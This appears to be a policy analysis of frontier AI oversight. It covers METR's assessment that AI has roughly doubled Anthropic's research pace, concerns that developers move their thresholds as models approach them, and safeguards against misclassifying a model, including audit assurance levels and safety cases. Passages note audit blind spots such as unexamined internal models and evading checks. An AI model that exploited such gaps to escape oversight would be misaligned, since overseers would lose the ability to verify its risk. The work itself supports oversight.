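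In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or Anthropic's weaker models leading to catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* argued that Anthropic had not adequately supported this conclusion. One reason was that AI might speed up research dangerously before it could automate all of it.

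By August, Anthropic was saying publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, which METR had read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's view that Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold in July was therefore close to Anthropic's private assessment.

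METR's staff spent more than eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees for a fuller study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Their main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The table gives the estimates as reported in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

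| Basis for the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Index scores since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same scores under other reasonable methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index scores with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

With this much uncertainty, the difference between 1.97 and 2 means very little, but the gap between 1.9 and 1.4 matters more. METR suggests two explanations for that gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old one. This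 might still satisfy the policy, which only requires that automation plausibly account for much of the doubling.

A company can double its pace without releasing any model that looks alarming on its own. Mowshowitz notes that Model 2, which Anthropic uses only internally, scored 1.5 points higher on the index than Mythos 5, or about a month's progress. A tester could easily overlook a gain of that size. Twelve such gains in a year would total 18 points, compared with nine at half the pace. Someone would see the doubling only by comparing a long series of models with an earlier series.

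Tests of a single model can therefore be reassuring without showing whether progress is accelerating. Anthropic estimated that a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85% on CoBench, a set of problems its staff had already solved. Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Anthropic similarly reported that Mythos 5.1 was well below its human researchers and in line with current trends. But if the trend has become steeper, a model in line with it can still be part of the acceleration.

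Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that including recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9, so testing only released models would have shown a slower trend.

### From "not yet" to "met"

Anthropic regards a doubling of its pace as an early warning. The danger it worries about most is AI improving AI so quickly that the effective scale of its models grows by a factor of 1,000 to 10 billion in a year. The warning is closer to the danger than these figures suggest, because if a normal year brings a ninefold gain, a 1,000-fold gain takes only slightly more than three times the normal pace. Someone who expects acceleration to compound therefore has a strong reason to respond at 1.97 times the normal pace as well as at 2 times.

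At the start of November 2026, Anthropic added text on AI safety to the prospectus for its stock market listing, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Anthropic warned investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. A few days later, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued that Anthropic had already met it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Later that month, Zinner reported, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on progress it expected.

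Cotra also worked out how much AI must be helping researchers if the overall pace of progress has doubled. In Anthropic's illustration, a doubled pace means an 81-fold gain in a year. If computing power still only triples, methods have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three normal years of such progress in one. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so if labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, they would have to work about 3² = 9 times as fast. Cotra first estimated four to nine times and now estimates perhaps ten, because the easiest improvements are made first.

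Anthropic's staff informally reported a twelvefold boost in their productivity. This agrees with the estimate from Cotra's model and gives it some support, but people are poor judges of their own productivity, and the model is very simple.

On its central estimate, Anthropic was not wrong to say "not yet" in August. But its researchers thought it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold, and the expected-loss rule would then favour declaring the threshold met unless a false declaration was much more harmful than a late one. A declaration would have meant that Anthropic should already have finished its planned safeguards, such as complete records of AI development and better internal testing for jailbreaks, but it would not have required the company to stop. Anthropic met its goal for jailbreak testing only in October, so if it crossed the threshold in July, at least one safeguard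 was late.

### Whether developers move their thresholds

Critics say that developers rewrite their thresholds as they get close to them, and the dates of Anthropic's revisions give this some support. Anthropic lists four versions of its policy in the 29 months before February 2026 and five between 24 February and 8 July 2026. The last took effect a week before the cut-off date for the August Risk Report. That version spelled out that progress must also be double the fastest earlier pace, which can only make the threshold harder to meet.

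In an earlier example from biology, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4. The standard no longer required protection against employees who already had access to the systems that handle the model's weights.

Mowshowitz expects that if a model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, any leading developer will change or ignore the threshold. This would defeat the purpose of committing in advance, because a company preparing a release can easily persuade itself that the danger is not real. But Mowshowitz also expects developers to treat an obviously dangerous model as though it had crossed a threshold.

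The reply that the first thresholds were poorly drawn is partly true. Anthropic had set its threshold for self-copying too low, and its quick biology tests could no longer distinguish safe models from dangerous ones. Mowshowitz accepts that developers must sometimes be able to loosen their rules, because otherwise they would never dare to write strict ones. A developer that could not correct a bad threshold would also waste safeguards on harmless models.

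The evidence does not support the strongest version of the charge. OpenAI applied its published definition of Critical to Astra, even though this delayed a flagship model. Anthropic eventually declared its research threshold met under the stricter wording, so the July change can have delayed the declaration by only a few months. But by then Anthropic had dropped its original promise to pause, which, as GovAI notes, covered both development and release. This made the declaration easier, because Anthropic no longer had to stop when it crossed the threshold.

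Timing and motive matter more than the number of revisions. A change deserves more trust if the company makes it well before any model is close to the threshold and explains which evidence showed that the old wording was wrong. Anthropic's 2025 change to its security standard came too late to meet the first condition. Its July 2026 change is a less clear case. The company gave a reason that fits the threshold's purpose, but made the change when it thought it was just below the threshold.

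### What outsiders cannot check

METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious concern, since a detailed account of how AI speeds up research could help competitors do the same. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss.

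The redactions keep outsiders from examining some of the central questions. According to Cotra, Anthropic removed METR's reasons for thinking that AI is the main cause of the acceleration. Mowshowitz says it also removed the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further progress. METR also saw Anthropic's forecasts for a future model. Those forecasts would be especially useful for checking Anthropic's claim that it has met a threshold on expected progress.

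Anthropic also redacts its own reports. In its risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic said that some of the redacted text could help people misuse its models and some was commercially sensitive. The contents page of its February 2026 Risk Report lists one item only as "Appendix redacted", so readers can't tell which kind of reason applies.

The August report raises a different problem because its public and private versions expressed different levels of doubt. Readers can see a blacked-out paragraph and allow for it, but nobody could have known from the public version that "not yet by a factor of 2" meant the estimate was just below two and a crossing was plausible. METR discovered this only because Anthropic gave it the private version. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the whole report but, according to Mowshowitz, had not done so when the report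 came out.

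## Safeguards against a wrong first classification

Six arrangements can catch a wrong classification or limit the harm it does. One is outside review, such as METR's work on Anthropic. Most of the evidence about the six comes from individual cases, so it shows how each one fails more clearly than how often it works.

### Presuming the higher tier

A regulator or developer can start every new system in the higher tier and move it down only when someone shows that the lower tier is enough. American law automatically places new types of medical device in class III, and Anthropic took the same approach with Claude Opus 4.

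The presumption works even when there is almost no evidence. With Astra, it also gave OpenAI time to prepare safeguards before the release. That one success doesn't show how often such precautions are unnecessary, and the 2025 biology safeguards may not have been needed.

Presuming that a system is high-risk is more burdensome when a harmless system can't easily move to a lower tier, as was the case for medical devices before the De Novo route existed. AI developers have a similar difficulty. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) points out that capability tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do. If no test can show that an ability is absent, the presumption never ends, and a company under commercial pressure may instead start requiring proof that a system is dangerous.

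A higher tier also protects nobody unless stricter requirements come with it, and for metal-on-metal hips they did not.

### Leaving a margin below the threshold

With a safety margin, people act before a system reaches the level they think is dangerous, as Google DeepMind does with its early-warning tests.

The right size for the margin depends on the pace of progress and the quality of the tests. Suppose the effective scale of models grows ninefold a year, the tests are six months apart, and safeguards take two months to prepare. Over those eight months, scale grows by a factor of

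9^(8/12) ≈ 4.3.

A sixfold margin would be enough. But if weak elicitation made the model appear to be half its real scale, the developer would need a margin of about 8.7 times. If the pace of progress doubled, so that scale grew 81-fold a year, the developer would need a margin of nearly 19 times, even with perfect tests.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches a safety margin that allows for a year of expected gains from better prompting and tools, and for some further training. Once improvements to the model use up that margin, the developer must make a new argument that the model is safe.

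The drawback of a safety margin is that some harmless models get safeguards early. Measurement is the harder problem, because developers cannot reliably predict how much ability a given increase in scale will add, and scores can jump between tests.

### A minimum for every tier

If every tier requires some assurance, a misclassified system still gets examined. FDA's general controls and the graded approach in nuclear safety both work this way. For AI, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends a limited outside audit as the minimum for all frontier systems, meaning general-purpose ones no more than a year behind the best. It estimates, with great uncertainty, that such an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000.

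A minimum requirement is most useful if it tests the assumption behind the classification. For a class II morcellator, a required literature search on hidden cancers would have cost little, unlike a clinical trial.

Regulators could also pick some lower-tier systems at random and examine them as thoroughly as higher-tier ones. If 2% of the systems were in too low a tier, 100 checks would have an 87% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). The checks would help regulators estimate how often classifications are wrong, which accident investigations and recalls cannot do. But for medical devices, at $870,000 for each premarket review, 100 checks would cost FDA $87 million, not counting the makers' trials.

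The minimum level of assurance can easily be too shallow. Brundage and colleagues concede that their limited audit would miss abilities that only sophisticated elicitation reveals. Some requirements are also largely ignored in practice, as when hospitals failed to report injuries from morcellators.

### Triggers for reclassification

A fixed trigger is an event after which people must reconsider a classification, even if they do not suspect it is wrong. The table gives an existing rule of this kind for each type of event, and a case in which people did not reconsider.

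| Event | Existing rule | Missed opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| Design change | Since 2020, American law has required new assessments of significant changes to modified airliners | Boeing let MCAS move the stabilizer about four times as far without updating its safety analysis |
| New use | A device with a new intended use cannot use the 510(k) route | FDA treated removal of the whole uterus as the same intended use as removal of fibroids |
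| Incident | OpenAI expects staff to pause work if they cannot explain a serious alarm within 30 minutes | The Nimrod team did not revisit its fire rating after a hot-air duct burst on another aircraft |
| Test result | Google DeepMind's early-warning tests prompt it to prepare safeguards | Boeing kept its rating after a pilot took more than ten seconds to react in a simulator |
| Elapsed time | Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months | FDA took 29 years to require premarket approval for metal-on-metal hips |

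A rule is not enough if people ignore it. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* lists missing or neglected procedures for managing change among the failings behind accidents.

Caputo and colleagues want developers to classify a model repeatedly, from before its main training run until after its release. Brundage and colleagues would match the timing of audits to what is changing. Auditors would examine a company's governance once or twice a year, review major releases and serious incidents as they happened, and monitor software settings automatically. An audit finding would lapse when its main assumptions stopped being true. Having findings lapse is a good default because a company would then have to act to keep a favourable one.

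A trigger can also miss a series of small changes. Suppose a developer reassesses a model only if a new version scores at least 10% higher than the previous one. Twelve improvements of 9% would never trigger a review, although together they would multiply the score by 2.8 (1.09¹²). The developer should therefore compare each version with the last one that it fully assessed. Triggers also create repeated work, and if there are too many, staff may start to treat every review as routine.

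### Independent review and the AI Assurance Levels

Independent reviewers have less reason than the developer to prefer a low tier, so they can check the developer's classification or make their own. IEC 61508 and the European device rules both rely on such reviewers.

The arrangement is still weak for AI. The Federation of American Scientists observed in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (September 2026) that safety claims still relied entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by assessors they had chosen.

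Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). These describe how much confidence an audit can justify, so an auditor could conclude at a high AAL that a company's safeguards are poor.

| Level | Duration | Access | What the auditors still assume | Who performs it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | The company's statements are true | One evaluation organisation or a small team |
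| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months | Some access to the model's internal workings, samples of training logs, unredacted safety documents, and interviews across the company | The parts they sampled are typical, and the company is not actively deceiving them | Accredited evaluators, with specialist subcontractors |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | Full access to all models, continuous monitoring, and authority to examine any system or decision | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several accredited auditors, supervised by an oversight body and paid by someone other than the company |
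| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, and inspections at short notice | Nobody has found a completely new way to evade the checks or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography | Accredited lead auditors and subcontractors, probably with government involvement |

AAL-4 is meant to give the kind of confidence countries need when they verify an arms control treaty. Brundage and colleagues think governments would probably have to take part, to give the audit legitimacy, enforce it and provide access to national security information. The auditors might have to come from several countries and hold security clearances. In January 2026 they considered AAL-4 infeasible, but thought it might become possible in late 2027 if serious investment began soon. They estimated that AAL-2 would cost $1 million or more, and the two highest levels several million dollars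 a year.

METR's study of Anthropic resembled AAL-2 in some ways but focused on one threshold. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to consider the whole company. Otherwise, an auditor might correctly find that a public model is well controlled but miss a riskier model that staff use internally.

Several companies have accepted more outside access. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, proposed that developers engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. He wants legislation to cover embedded evaluators too.

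Access alone doesn't make an evaluation useful, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) points out. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could miss the main ways harm arises, or protect companies more than people. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly criticises OpenAI's proposals for regulation for describing how federal law should override state law in much more detail than how to measure risks, define thresholds or set up the institutions that would assess models.

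A company that chooses and pays its auditor can look for a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose standard terms of engagement and a waiting period before people move between companies and auditors. Under their proposal, auditors would also draw an unfavourable conclusion if a company withheld information without a good reason. Even honest reviewers can share the developer's mistake, as the FAA shared Boeing's mistaken assumptions about pilots.

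### A safety case for the particular system

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a specific use. When a safety case replaces a tier, the developer chooses the tests and has to explain why they are sufficient. According to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025), safety cases spread through British industry after disasters such as the 1957 Windscale reactor fire and the 1988 loss of the Piper Alpha oil platform.

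Safety cases suit unusual systems for which regulators cannot yet write good rules. Buhl and colleagues note that fixed rules can become outdated but are usually easier for outsiders to check and cheaper for developers to follow. Reviewers have to examine each safety case individually, so the approach is most practical when there are few developers.

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposes a stricter method built around a search for defeaters, which are reasons why the argument may fail. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false, such as a past failure of a kind the developer called impossible. An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence does not support the claim, for example because the developer tested an earlier version of the software.

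The developer first breaks the main claim into smaller ones, each supported by evidence or further claims. Where possible, the smaller claims should together guarantee the larger one. For example, an argument that covers hazards one by one also needs a claim that the list of hazards is complete, which gives critics a reason to look for a missing hazard.

Next, the developer asks whether the evidence separates each claim from its opposite. For a claim *c* and evidence *e*, one measure is

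(P(*e* | *c*) − P(*e* | not *c*)) / (P(*e* | *c*) + P(*e* | not *c*)).

Strong evidence for a claim gives a value near 1. Evidence that is equally likely whether the claim is true or false gives 0, and evidence against the claim gives a negative number. Bloomfield and Rushby usually prefer rough judgements such as "low" or "high" to exact figures.

The team can also write a countercase, which argues that the system is unsafe. The team must respond to each defeater (a reason to doubt the safety case) by answering it, changing the system or the argument, or recording the remaining doubt and deciding whether to accept it. The safety case is ready when no credible doubt remains that would change its conclusion.

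This standard is hard to meet. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to seven parts of an argument that a model could not help hackers. Being 95% confident in all seven together required 99.3% confidence in each, because 0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95. NASA researchers also knew of little evidence that any proposed way of calculating confidence in such arguments gives trustworthy results. The numbers are therefore more useful for finding weak points than for proving that a system is safe enough.

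### Whether the decision-maker understands the case

A decision-maker can approve a well-written safety case without understanding it, and AI makes such documents easier to produce. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues proposed a response to this problem in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (August 2026).

The developer would prepare an Understanding Basis, which extends the safety case to explain why the available understanding is sufficient. In it, the developer would identify simplifications that are not literally true and justify treating them as true enough. The developer would also compare the case with outside knowledge and look for "pathological coherence", where an argument fits together only because it leaves out awkward facts.

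The decision-maker would then write a Personal Understanding Statement about the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision, and the reasons for framing the decision that way. The decision-maker should be able to reason about, explain, challenge and revise each of these, and predict what would follow from a change. Possible tests include defending the case without AI assistance and responding to a plausible but flawed argument written by AI.

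Nobody has to understand every detail. A decision-maker can rely on an expert but must say why that trust is justified. A register records what the decision-maker does not understand and whether the decision depends on it. If it does, the decision-maker must learn more, justify relying on someone else, or decline to decide.

The researchers tried the method on a fictional robotics company and on a book's argument that superhuman AI would kill everyone. They also devised tests of understanding, but nobody had taken them yet. The proposal addresses a real problem. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalls that officials signed off the Nimrod safety case during a PowerPoint session, and that very few of the people who operated the aircraft knew the safety case existed.

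### Motivated reasoning

A developer that can tailor its safety argument can also work backwards from the answer it wants. For example, it could choose tests that the model is likely to fail and then argue that the model lacks the ability. Hawkins lists related criticisms by the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, who says that teams look for evidence that the system is safe, write the safety case after finishing the design, and treat it as paperwork. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research showing that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a case free of such bias.

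Barrett and colleagues (2025) accept that developers will argue for their own systems and propose that others argue against them, as in a court. The team first criticises its own safety case, then colleagues who did not write it look for flaws, and then outside reviewers do the same. One outside review of a missile defence system found a risk of accidental launch. A participant attributed the finding partly to the reviewers being less biased towards confirming that the system was safe. Hawkins proposes that teams look for challenges after each step of the argument, while they can still change the design.

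Opposing reviewers are a good safeguard against a wrong first classification if they have enough information and time. In court, the defence does not control the prosecution's evidence or choose the verdict, whereas an AI developer usually controls the evidence and makes the final decision. Opposing reviewers are therefore a weaker safeguard in a company than opposing lawyers are in court, unless someone other than the developer can require disclosure or delay the release.

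Haddon-Cave still called safety cases "invaluable", but wanted the armed services to write their own, with a major role for the people who maintain and operate the equipment. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly think safety cases work, but Habli, Alexander and Hawkins find the objection about confirmation bias credible and treat the benefits as unproven. Until there is better evidence, requiring a safety case in addition to the tier's minimum requirements is safer than letting a developer use one to avoid them.

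### A model that passes every quick test

Suppose a company has a new model that passes every quick test of whether it could help a novice make a known biological weapon. A laboratory trial would give better evidence but take six months. The company wants to release the model next week.

Before the tests, the assessors thought there was a 10% chance that the model was dangerous. They think a dangerous model would pass every test 95% of the time and a harmless one 60% of the time. On the measure of evidence above, the result scores only 0.23 in favour of danger. But it raises the probability of danger to

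(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.60) ≈ 15%.

If underclassification is 50 times as bad as overclassification, the threshold under the expected-loss rule is about 2%, so the company should use the higher tier while it waits for the trial.

| Arrangement | What it requires on the first day | Main weakness in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Presumption | Apply the higher tier's safeguards, including to staff and contractors | It could last indefinitely |
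| Safety margin | Treat the margin as used up, because the quick tests can no longer show how far the model is from danger | It relies on tests the model has already mastered |
| Minimum assurance | Monitor use, report incidents and arrange a limited outside audit | A short audit may miss what a skilled user could do |
| Fixed triggers | Set a date for the trial result, and reassess sooner after further training, new tools or an incident | Small changes may not count |
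| Independent review | Give reviewers the full test results and a version of the model without safeguards | They cannot know the trial result early either |
| Safety case | Argue that the model is safe enough with the higher tier's safeguards, without claiming that it is harmless | The company wants to release the model |

The company could still release the model next week if its safeguards were ready and the safety case passed review. If not, it would have to wait or restrict access.

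The company should also decide on the first day which trial result would justify the lower tier. If the trial wrongly finds danger in 5% of harmless models and detects 80% of dangerous ones, a result that finds no danger still leaves a 3.6% chance that the model is dangerous, which is above the threshold. With the same false-alarm rate, detecting 90% of dangerous models lowers that chance to 1.8%, and the company can move the model down. Detecting only 36% leaves it at nearly 11%. If the trial is too small to reach a high enough detection rate, six months of work will not change the tier.

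The presumption protects people while evidence is missing, and the fixed triggers complement it because the trial date prevents it from continuing by default. The triggers also deal with newer models. If effective scale grows ninefold a year, it would triple during the trial, so a reassuring result for this model would not automatically apply to its successor.

Independent review and the safety case also work well together. The case gives reviewers specific claims to challenge, and the reviewers counter the company's wish to release the model. But the reviewers need to run some tests of their own. If they and the company each miss a dangerous model 30% of the time for unrelated reasons, both miss it 9% of the time. If the reviewers only reread the company's results, both could miss it close to 30% of the time.

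Adding a safety margin to a safety case based on the same quick tests would achieve much less, because one flaw in the tests could undermine both. While the company concentrates on biology, the general monitoring included in minimum assurance may reveal a danger that nobody had listed. An incident trigger would then force the company to reconsider the tier, though perhaps only after someone had been hurt.
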